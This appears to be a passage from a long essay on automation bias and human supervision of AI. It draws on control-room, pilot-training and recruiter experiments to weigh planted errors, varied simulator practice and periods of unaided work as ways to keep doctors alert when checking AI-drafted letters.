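A person can open a reading without taking it in. In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid, while 14 others diagnosed faults by hand. They warned the students with the aid that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong.

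Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. When the readings did not fit, the students who caught the error spent more time on each one than they had before. The others went through the readings at their usual pace. They kept checking but had apparently stopped paying attention to what the readings showed.

The second experiment tested this explanation by stopping the simulation as soon as students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what they had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Another four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of these four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when the display had shown a much lower one. The last student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why. Lack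 of knowledge is an unlikely cause, because students had to pass a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand before taking part (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010, *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment).

These lapses are a reason to use planted errors to measure checking. A hospital could log whether the doctor opens the chart before approving a draft, but the log would not show whether she compared the doses or only glanced at them. Planting a wrong dose in the draft would test whether she compared them.

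They also suggest that training should aim for more than extra checking. An injected failure that makes people open more windows achieves little unless they also notice when a window contradicts the advice. In the first experiment, the average student was already opening more than 90% of the necessary readings, so there was much more room to improve students' attention to the readings than the number they opened.

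### The first failure and the recovery of trust

People have difficulty with an aid's first error after a run of correct advice, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Manzey and colleagues measured it in their second experiment by giving half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Students who relied on that diagnosis would soon find out it was wrong, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

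Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure followed that wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had met one before. The reduction from 20% to 5% is large, but it rests on a difference of seven people. If the early failure had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in 20. The share of students who follow a first wrong diagnosis also varies widely between the group's experiments. It was about 20% here, 43% in the experiment with three versions of the aid, and 74% in the one with missed faults, though the last figure is not strictly comparable because those students had already seen the aid miss faults. None of these numbers reliably predicts how often people would go wrong in a real control room.

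The number of correct diagnoses the students received in between, five or 20, made no detectable difference. Among those with no earlier failure, six of 22 went wrong after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. If complacency built up steadily with every success, more students should have gone wrong after 20. But 20 correct diagnoses fit into a two-hour session, and a real operator might see thousands.

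The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Among those who worked for two hours, an early failure caused a sharp drop in trust that was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust rose over the next ten but never reached the level of the students who had seen no failure. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it takes about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. This estimate is rough because the last rating before the second failure came after only 15. The counting rule predicts about the same number for people who initially expected the aid to be wrong 5% of the time (1/0.05 − 1 = 19), so the students' distrust may have been reasonable.

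Over the two hours, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference showed no sign of shrinking as their trust returned, and they did not take measurably longer to check. An employer who injects failures would want people to check more without remaining distrustful or slowing down, but it is unknown whether this effect lasts for months. In the experiment with a week between training and test, the differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the three-hour test.

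Trust may never recover if failures occur too often. If it takes about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one, injecting a failure into every tenth case would keep trust permanently low. Bainbridge's worry that operators would stop trusting the computer therefore seems more justified for frequent injections than for rare ones. Rare injections also have a drawback, because people tend to miss rare errors (the prevalence effect).

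### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. This is surprising because Manzey's own group had already published two experiments in which failures during training made people less complacent.

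The conflict is partly about the word "prevent". Failures in training reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and two of the 44 students who experienced an early failure still followed the next wrong diagnosis. The verdict on instructions fits the experiments well, since 18 of 42 students in one experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis even though all had been explicitly warned to check the aid. Simple practice also differs from practice with failures, because a person who practises with an aid that is always right may well learn to rely on it more.

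Researchers disagree about whether training that includes failures helps. The review's conclusion implies that it does not, whereas Manzey and colleagues suggest that experiencing failures may be an effective countermeasure. The experiments support the second view, at least for the kinds of failure people have already experienced and for periods of a few hours. They give no reason to believe that one course of training would protect operators for years.

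The review also says that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Training cannot remove this cause. A planted error may convince the doctor that she should read her forty drafts more carefully, but it does not give her more time to read them.

People seem to skip the most laborious checks first. Students in the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for simple faults, but only 91.1% for the most complex faults, where checking required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. Students with the most automated aid skipped these interventions most often. Making a check quicker, for instance by showing the charted dose beside the draft, might therefore help as much as planting errors, without deceiving anyone.

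### Telling people how good the system is

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and those with an AI knew its accuracy in advance. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters with the 75% AI performed better than those with the 85% AI. They spent longer on each application and were less inclined to select the AI's candidate automatically.

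If everyone had accepted the AI's recommendations, the group with the better AI would have been about ten percentage points more accurate. The recruiters with the worse AI more than made up the difference through their own effort. This is good evidence that an AI's quality affects how hard people work. But the participants knew the AI was imperfect, whereas covertly injected failures rely on surprise. A 25% error rate is also far higher than any sensible programme of planted errors would produce.

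The HBS AI Institute adds that the recruiters learned where the AI was weak. They could do this because the AI made the errors itself, and the errors presumably followed some pattern. Planted errors follow whatever pattern their designer chose, so users who study them may learn that pattern instead of the AI's. A clinic could reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes its AI has made.

Dell'Acqua does not recommend giving people worse AI. A company that did so could not block the additional bad advice before it did harm, as it can with failures it injects deliberately. To direct people's effort to where it is useful without lowering the quality of the advice, he suggests that designers could signal uncertainty in borderline cases or ask people to form a view before showing them the recommendation.

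The recruiters' behaviour may also help explain why warnings had only a weak effect in the control-room experiments. People who are told that an AI is right 75% of the time can work out how much checking is worthwhile, which they can't do if told only that it can make mistakes. But the recruiters later experienced their AI's errors too, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect was due to the figure alone.

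### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance, which means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement, could cancel the benefit of any extra errors that people catch. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues with three versions of the aid, students working by hand diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly, while students with an aid reached nearly 100% when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. If those rates held for an aid that was wrong 2% of the time, its users would diagnose about 99% of faults correctly. Someone who lost trust in the aid and went back to working by hand would misdiagnose about nine faults in every hundred instead of about one.

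By the same figures, the aid is worth using until it is wrong about one time in five. This is a rough guide, because people would presumably check a bad aid more carefully than a good one. But it shows how much harm excessive distrust could do. Occasional planted errors would have to prevent many mistakes to make up for even a few users abandoning a good system.

The students who experienced an early failure do not seem to have abandoned the aid, since their trust recovered and they verified its diagnoses no more slowly than the other students did. But settling the question would require knowing how often they rejected correct diagnoses, which neither result shows directly.

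Under-reliance increased in an experiment with ChatGPT that used written instruction instead of failures. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru randomly assigned final-year pupils at Estonian high schools to a control group or to a group that received a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The text did not make pupils significantly less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but it led them to ignore more of the correct ones.

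This outcome is worse than a shift in criterion, which should have made the pupils reject more of the wrong advice too, although the experiment could easily have missed a small gain. Perhaps the text made them doubt ChatGPT without helping them tell which answers to doubt. Seeing actual errors, followed by an explanation, might teach that better, because people would see what a wrong answer looks like and how they could have caught it.

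Anyone who plants errors should therefore also count the good advice that people reject. The doctor could catch every planted dosing error by discarding all forty drafts and writing the replies herself, and a clinic that scored only the planted errors would give her a perfect score.

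## Simulated failures and the skill of taking over

An operator who rightly stops trusting the automation still has to do its job. For decades, airlines have prepared pilots for this by making aircraft systems fail in simulators. Pilots respond very well to failures that happen as they did in training, but many do badly when the same failure happens in a different way. More varied practice seems to help.

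### What pilots and reactor operators practise

In a recurrent training session, two pilots fly what looks like an ordinary trip while an instructor at a console behind them triggers failures. The instructor might cut an engine just after the aircraft has gained too much speed to stop on the runway. The pilots have to keep the aircraft straight and climbing, work out which engine has failed and go through the right checklist. On another flight the autopilot might disconnect, or an instrument might give a false reading. Afterwards the instructor discusses with the pilots what they did.

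European rules normally require pilots to take a proficiency check every six months, which includes an engine failure during take-off. Recurrent training must also cover the major failures of the aircraft's systems every three years. Under the standard American rules, captains have a check or a simulator course every six months and other pilots every twelve, though many airlines follow approved programmes with their own intervals. Licensed control-room operators at nuclear power stations in the United States take an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. They also rehearse prescribed events, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, on a one- or two-year cycle.

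According to an older NASA project description, pilots get few chances in training to practise emergency procedures, and many of those procedures deal with the broken part but do little to help the crew manage the whole situation.

The sessions also tend to be predictable, partly because an examiner who wants to compare pilots fairly has to give them all much the same test. Pilots can often guess what is about to happen from the pattern of the simulation, according to Inside Science.

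It is hard to show that the sessions prevent accidents. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* credits pilot training with improving safety, and reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years. Aircraft, engines and air traffic control also improved over that period, so the fall is weak evidence for the effect of training. Accidents are also now too rare to show whether a new course works. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) discuss this difficulty in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*. At 0.14 per million, an airline with half a million flights a year would expect one fatal accident in about 14 years. Even if a course halved the risk, it would take many decades for the accident record to show it. Researchers therefore have to judge the training by how pilots perform in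 more simulations.

### The same emergency in an unfamiliar form

In a 2013 study, Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested what pilots learn from predictable training sessions. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a realistic simulator. The pilots faced an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the air meets them at too steep an angle.

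All 18 pilots responded correctly to each of these emergencies when it was presented the way it usually is in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study. The researchers also presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met in training. Kinney (2018) reports in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise* that the pilots' responses were then less appropriate and more variable, and that some pilots could not tell what was happening.

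The likely explanation is that predictable drills give pilots no practice at recognising a failure. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail can prepare his response in advance, but in flight he has to recognise the failure first. Geven made this point in the press release, saying that people lack these recognition skills until they learn them. A perfect score on a familiar drill is therefore weak evidence that a pilot could handle the same failure on an ordinary flight.

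Kinney criticises the experiment because the researchers told the pilots that they were not assessing anyone's personal skill, which may have made the pilots try less hard. Kinney also objects that the second pilot in the cockpit was working with the researchers and did only what the participant asked, whereas real crews solve problems together. First officers who took part therefore sat beside a strangely passive captain.

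If the briefing and the passive colleague were the same throughout, these oddities cannot easily explain why the pilots did so much worse in the unfamiliar versions, but they could have exaggerated the difference. A silent colleague does more harm when the crew has to work out what is wrong than when everyone knows the right answer. A normal colleague might have helped some of the pilots who failed to recognise an emergency.

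General experience does not solve the problem either. Kinney describes a study by McKinney and Davis in which experienced pilots rated the decisions described in US Air Force accident reports. Crews with more flying hours made better decisions when they had practised the whole situation before, but not when a practised malfunction occurred within a wider emergency that was new to them.

### Lack of recognition or the effect of shock

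The pilots in Casner and his colleagues' study might also have done badly because they were shocked. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) explain in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* that researchers distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a fast, automatic bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise is the reaction to a mismatch between what a person expects and what he perceives. It can build slowly, and the absence of something expected can cause it.

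The two explanations call for different training. Pilots who fail to recognise an emergency need to see it in more forms, while pilots whose shock stops them from using what they know need to learn how to recover from the shock.

The crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009, which killed 50 people, fits either account. When the aircraft warned of a stall, the captain pulled back on the controls and applied only about 75% power, when he should have lowered the nose and applied full power. He had nearly 3,400 flying hours, and pilots routinely practise stalls on approach. He may have pulled back by reflex, or he may never have understood that the aircraft was stalling.

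Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) compared how airline pilots recovered from a stall they expected and from one that surprised them. According to Kinney, only three quarters followed the standard procedure successfully when surprised, although they recovered without losing much height. Kinney objects that the experimenters had distracted the pilots just beforehand, partly by asking them to rate how sick they felt, so distraction could have caused some of the errors.

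Kinney's experiments partly support both explanations. University students and general aviation pilots flew a simulator through expected and unexpected engine failures and stalls while she recorded their heart rate, pupils and eye movements. They performed worse when the event was unexpected, and the commercially licensed pilots did not do significantly better than the others. During the unexpected engine failure, the pilots showed signs of startle and narrowed their attention to a few instruments. During the unexpected stall, their eye movements suggested they had not recognised it. Pilots with stronger physical reactions did not perform worse, which suggests that shock is not the whole explanation.

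Training people to recover from shock has had mixed results. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published an experiment in which airline pilots learned a technique for managing startle and then gathered information more effectively after an unexpected event in the simulator. Hancock and colleagues describe a similar technique in which pilots relax their muscles and breathe deeply, say aloud what they see and hear, and then question their assumptions about what is wrong. Nineteen pilots trained in it improved in the simulator and said they would use it in future. In a follow-up, only a small percentage had used it when something unexpected happened on a real flight. The training may have been too brief, or their colleagues in the cockpit may not have learned the technique.

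### Practice that varies

Annemarie Landman's group also tested whether less predictable practice prepares pilots better, according to Inside Science. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot made 14 short flights, about half an hour in all, and either an engine or the rudder failed on every flight.

Ten of the pilots trained with predictable failures. Before each set of flights, the researchers told them what would fail and how to respond, and then had them repeat the exercise. The other ten knew only that something would fail and had to work out what it was. The researchers explained the failure and the response after the first attempt. For this group, they also mixed the types of failure and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the fault.

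Then all 20 took a test at a different airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The stronger engine now tended to roll the aircraft towards the weaker one, and below about 80 knots the pilot could not correct the roll if the good engine was at high power. Adding power, the natural reaction to flying too slowly, therefore made the roll worse. The pilot could land by staying fast, or by using little power and descending steeply, but neither group had practised such a landing.

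| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |

Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and three responded to the roll by adding power. The groups are small, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Taken separately, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100% after varied practice, and from about 3% to 56% after predictable practice. But chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

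The varied group apparently had a better understanding of how power, speed and control affected one another. These pilots did not name the engine failure any faster, and a separate landing exercise before and after practice showed no difference in manual skill between the groups. The varied failures seem to have taught a principle that worked in a new situation, which fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies.

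The benefit may not extend to unrelated faults. In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to name the problem and the predictable group 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that half an hour of training with surprises made the pilots better at handling surprises in general, although with nine valid results in each group, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

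The varied group took longer to identify the failures during practice. An airline that judged its courses by pilots' performance during practice might therefore keep the predictable course and drop the one that prepared pilots better.

The experiment changed two things at once, because the varied group did not know what would fail and also met a wider range of circumstances. If the wider range produced most of the benefit, an employer could announce every exercise and still get good results. If not knowing mattered more, people would have to work out each fault for themselves, but the employer could still tell them they were in an exercise. Neither explanation requires injecting failures covertly into live work. The pilots took the test soon after practising, so the experiment does not show how long the advantage lasts.

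### What a simulator can and cannot copy

A simulator lets people safely make mistakes that could be fatal in real work. The four pilots who lost control near the ground could have died in a real aircraft, where even a simulated failure carries some risk. In the simulator, the researchers stopped the flight. They could also give each pilot 14 failures in half an hour and repeat the same fault in different winds. In live work, an operator might wait years for one such failure and then get only one attempt at handling it, in whatever conditions happened to exist.

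It is much harder to simulate an ordinary day, because pilots come to a session alert and expecting trouble. Hancock and colleagues note that people are difficult to truly startle in a simulator. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* included extra scenarios meant to be highly surprising, because surprising enough of the pilots was expected to be difficult. Even in the test that so many of the predictable group failed, those pilots rated their surprise at only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

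A simulator session can therefore show whether a pilot can handle a failure, but it is a poor guide to whether he would be paying attention after seven uneventful hours at night, which limits its use against complacency. The pilot also knows he is safe whatever he does. In a real emergency, fear could make him slower or the stakes could make him more careful, and a simulator cannot easily show which.

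### How far the comparison with AI supervision holds

An engine failure gives the crew plenty of signs that something is wrong. The aircraft swings to one side, instruments change and a warning appears. A wrong dose in an AI-written draft looks the same as a right one. Suppose that n is the chance that a person notices a failure, and h the chance that she handles it properly once she has noticed. Her chance of success is

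n × h

If a drill raised h, the share of noticed failures that an operator handles correctly, from 50% to 90%, a pilot who notices 99% of engine failures would go from handling about 50% of them correctly to about 89%. A doctor who notices only 20% of wrong drafts would go from 10% to 18%. The doctor's h is probably high already, because correcting a dose is easy once she has seen that it is wrong. She needs a higher n, the share of errors she notices, and practice at taking over does little to raise it.

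The false airspeed reading resembles her problem more closely than the engine failure does. The airspeed shown was plausible but wrong, and pilots could detect the error by comparing it with the aircraft's other readings. They took around two minutes to name the fault, about six times as long as for the engine failure, even though the experiment was full of malfunctions. The comparison is rough, because the error started tiny and grew by one knot per second. But it suggests that even trained people who expect trouble are slow to identify a failure with no obvious signs.

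Aviation also has a catalogue of known failures, with a checklist for many of them. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) explains why some kinds of automation are easier to catalogue than others. A lift is a fairly closed system because it moves in an empty shaft and stops at a fixed set of floors. Street traffic is an open system, where more can happen than designers can list. By this distinction, an AI that answers patients' letters is much closer to an open system.

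Even in aviation, the catalogue of known failures has gaps. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was near a stall. Its designers expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure as a known fault with its own checklist. In two fatal crashes, a false sensor signal triggered MCAS and also set off many other alarms and instrument errors. The pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems when MCAS began to push the nose down. A drill on the known fault alone would have left out the confusion that made the fault so hard to recognise.

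van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person who understood how aircraft fly could have seen through the false signal, because an aircraft that is climbing and accelerating normally is not stalling. A doctor can use the same kind of reasoning. If a draft tells a patient to keep taking a drug that another doctor stopped last month, nothing in the letter need look odd, but it doesn't fit the rest of her chart. Practice that teaches people to compare advice with the wider situation might help with errors that nobody has listed.

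A clinic could use the same form of training too. It could give its doctors an hour with copies of old drafts and the matching charts, with a mix of wrong doses, omissions and confused identities in some of the drafts. The doctors would look for the errors, and the clinic would then explain how they could have caught each one. No patient would be at risk, and nobody would need to deceive the doctors about their live work. The simulated life-support experiments give some reason to expect a benefit, though perhaps only for the kinds of error included. Doctors will also look harder than they do on a busy afternoon, because they know that the hour contains errors.

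Aviation's methods are much better suited to handling AI failures that are already obvious. When the pharmacist calls about three wrong doses since breakfast, the doctor knows something is wrong and has to act quickly. The clinic can write a checklist in advance that says who may switch the AI off, how to find the other affected patients and who will call them. Staff can rehearse it with a different error each time, and sometimes without the person who normally switches the AI off.

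Airlines can also insist on this kind of practice. Pilots and reactor operators need a current qualification to keep working, and their employers set aside paid time for the training. A medical licence does not normally depend on skill at supervising AI, so a clinic would have to find the time and set the standard itself. It might also have to revise the exercises often. An airliner's main systems can stay much the same for years, but a supplier may replace the model behind an AI assistant within months, and the new one may make different mistakes.

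## Turning the automation off instead of making it fail

An employer who wants people to stay good at a task can switch the automation off for a while and tell them to do the work themselves. This requires no planted faults or deception. It gives people far more practice than injected failures do, and in one experiment it also helped them catch the automation's failures for a short time afterwards. But people often do worse work without a good tool, and switching it off gives them no practice at noticing its errors.

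### How much practice each method gives

Suppose a clinic injects ten AI failures a year into a doctor's work, and each one makes her do without the AI for five minutes. She gets 50 minutes of practice a year. If the clinic instead turns the AI off for an hour every week, she gets about 50 hours, or 60 times as much.

The clinic can't close this gap by injecting more failures. It would need 600 a year to fill 50 hours. A doctor who reads forty drafts a day sees about 10,000 a year, so one draft in 17 would contain a planted error. If her trust in the AI recovered as slowly as the students' trust did in the life-support experiments, it would stay low. Someone would also have to write 600 believable errors and make sure none reached a patient.

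Openly turning the automation off works well for practising the skills a doctor needs in every case, such as reading a chart and choosing a dose. It gives less practice with emergencies, because an hour of ordinary work contains few of them, whereas the pilots in a simulator met 14 failures in half an hour. The doctor could work unaided every Tuesday for years without ever having to find out how many patients had received a wrong dose.

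### Which skills need the practice

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how years of automation affect airline pilots' skills by testing 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, almost three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

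The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. In one part of the test, they flew towards the airport without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. Out of 48 assignments of each kind, they strayed from the course once, from the speed by more than 10 knots seven times, and from the altitude by more than 300 feet five times. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from the course, and they missed the speed four times and the altitude once. They did worst when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing the assigned speed 12 times out of 32 in one of the two hand-flown versions. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with all these aids off, so the ability to fly by hand seems to last with little practice.

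The thinking tasks went much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All had learned to do this in their original training, but none reported practising it now. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They made most of their mistakes later, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven were at least two nautical miles out at the point where they had to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no such error.

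Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments, then made three instruments give false readings.

| Pilots (out of 16) who | Slow altimeter | Skewed heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Visibly checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

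Nearly every pilot noticed each problem, but several did not then check the other instruments. Even pilots who diagnosed a problem correctly often did so too late to prevent the consequences. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. The seven who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures, which would fit the poor results of predictable simulator sessions.

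Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. The second pilot in the cockpit also offered no advice, and a normal colleague would probably have caught some of the errors. But in an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand control had barely suffered, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

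American rules treat the two kinds of skill differently. When Casner and colleagues wrote, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight with no passengers, but flying on instruments required practice within the past six months. Those limits are meant for pilots who have stopped flying, whereas the pilots in the study had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year and still made these mistakes.

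Many airlines let pilots turn the automation off occasionally to practise, but what they practise depends on which part they turn off. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew without the autopilot while keeping the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough even to keep pilots sharp at scanning their instruments, and it gives them no practice at navigation. A clinic could make the same mistake by giving a doctor an AI-written outline and asking her to write the letter herself, because she would practise writing but not deciding what the patient needs to know.

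Pilots might also keep their skills by closely following what the automation does. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the 16 pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), but with so few pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause could also run the other way, since a pilot who cannot follow what the computer is doing may start thinking about something else. Casner and colleagues question whether people can learn to monitor a reliable system much better than they do now, so practice is the safer choice.

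### Manual work and the failures that follow it

A period of manual work may also make people better at monitoring automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people operate a flight simulation for three half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants had to catch.

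In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes and then handed it back to the automation. In another group, people took over only if they had been doing badly. A control group kept the automation throughout. All the groups caught few of the system's failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that used the manual period caught significantly more afterward.

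*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots. In the first ten minutes after the automation came back on, people in the two manual groups caught about 60% of the failures it missed, against roughly 30% in the control group. The gap narrowed over the rest of the experiment. A doubling is a large benefit from only ten minutes of manual work, but with so few people its size is uncertain.

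This result counts against the view that only failures keep people alert. Only the people working by hand improved, although they met no automation failures during those ten minutes and the control group still did.

Another possible explanation is that the manual spell may have worked like the burst of frequent targets that helped people find rare weapons in X-ray images. Someone who monitors the engines by hand has to find every malfunction, including those the automation would normally have caught. Or any change of routine might have made people more alert.

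An earlier experiment makes the first of these alternatives less likely. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave people the same three tasks, with automation that missed two of every 16 malfunctions for one group and seven of every 16 for the other. Both groups kept overlooking many of these failures, and the group that met seven did no better. Frequent failures were evidently not enough to keep people alert, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

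People did much better when the automation alternated between these two failure rates every ten minutes. After the first 40 minutes, they caught more than 80% of its failures. This supports injection, because it suggests that people keep watching an unpredictable system. A clinic that plants errors might do well to plant several in one week and none in the next. However, even the lower failure rate was one malfunction in eight, which nobody would tolerate in a system that matters. The finding may not hold for a system that is wrong once in 400 cases.

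Withdrawing the automation improves alertness only briefly. A doctor who works unaided on Tuesday morning is unlikely to read drafts more carefully on Thursday as a result. To stay alert, doctors would have to work unaided for part of every session. At the experiment's ratio of ten minutes in ninety, that would take about 53 minutes of an eight-hour day.

Switching much more often than that could worsen performance. Morrison describes preliminary results from people who switched between manual and automatic steering three to ten times in 20 minutes. Those who switched more performed worse, though perhaps they switched more because they were already struggling.

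### The cost of working without the tool

Withdrawal during live work has a price whenever the automation is better than the person. Let u be the share of cases that a doctor handles unaided for practice, and d the fall in her success rate while the AI is off. Let f be the share of her other cases in which the AI is unavailable or obviously broken, and g the improvement in those cases that the practice gives her. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the practice pays for itself when

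u × d < f × g

In the life-support experiments, students got about 91% of diagnoses right by hand and would have got about 99% right with an aid that was wrong 2% of the time, so d is eight percentage points. One hour of practice in a 40-hour week makes u 2.5%, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If the doctor has to work without the aid in 1% of her other cases, practice would have to raise her success in those cases by 20 percentage points to make up for that loss.

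That is impossible for someone who still gets 91% right by hand, but plausible for someone whose unaided success has dropped to 60%. If mistakes during a breakdown are ten times as harmful as mistakes on an ordinary day, an improvement of two points is enough. A clinic should therefore find out how well its doctors work unaided before deciding how much live practice they need.

The sum also leaves out that the patient whose case serves as practice takes the extra risk, while most of the benefit goes to other people later. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study by Pedersen and colleagues, the seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more in about three more examinations per hundred with the AI than after losing it. If that difference is real, about three in every hundred patients examined without the AI would be left with a polyp it would have helped to find, a risk few patients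 would volunteer to take.

Medical trainees already learn on real patients, with a supervisor who can step in before they do harm. The AI could similarly check the doctor's unaided answer before she sends it. She could also practise on old cases, where any mistakes she makes without the AI harm nobody. Turning the tool off during live work is easiest to justify when it mainly saves time, since the practice then takes extra staff hours but no patient receives worse care.

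People may also do worse just after losing an AI than if they had never used it. Liu and colleagues found this in three trials, with 1,222 participants in total, when they took an assistant away from people solving fraction or reading problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a person could get the answer by typing a single word. In the reading trial, people who had lost the assistant also skipped 8% of the final three problems, compared with 1% for people who had worked alone throughout. In the better controlled of the two fraction trials, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

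How people used the assistant seemed to matter in that same fraction trial. Of those who had it, 61% said they mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group that never had an assistant. This doesn't establish that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the comparison group, although both had worked unaided. They were probably already keener or more able, and the same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

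By contrast, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance in an older experiment, described in another part of their 1992 report. People did a task by hand for ten minutes, watched the computer do it for ten, and then took it back, four times over. But only six people took back each task, and going back to watching a dial takes less persistence than going back to a page of fractions.

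Given Liu and colleagues' results, doctors may perform worse at the start of an unaided hour. The researchers removed the assistant without notice and tested people on only three problems, so nobody knows whether performance would have recovered by the tenth problem or whether a warning would have prevented the drop. Until this is known, a clinic could announce the hour in advance and begin it with routine cases. The results are also a reason to hold such hours, because otherwise doctors may first experience the drop when the AI breaks down.

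### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor can also work unaided for part of a case. She reads the patient's message and chart, notes the dose and any follow-up she would recommend, and then opens the AI's draft. Mitchell and colleagues propose this order for people who supervise AI agents, partly because people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. They also suggest letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's output, and rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. These proposals come from a position paper and have not yet been shown to preserve skill.

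Having doctors decide before they read the AI's draft still looks promising. It exercises judgement, the part of the work that faded among the pilots, and leaves the typing to the AI. The patient still benefits from the AI's answer. If the draft leaves out a worrying blood test, the doctor may notice because the test is already in her notes. She would not discover the omission by reading the draft alone, however carefully.

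The clinic would also learn a lot about her unaided judgement without deceiving her. If she decided first on every fifth draft, at a minute each, it would take eight minutes a day, or about 33 hours a year, and leave a record of 2,000 decisions to compare with the AI's. A clinic that planted two wrong doses a month would have 24 results a year. The comparison is imperfect because a disagreement may mean that the AI is wrong, and she and the AI can make the same mistake. Someone would have to review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

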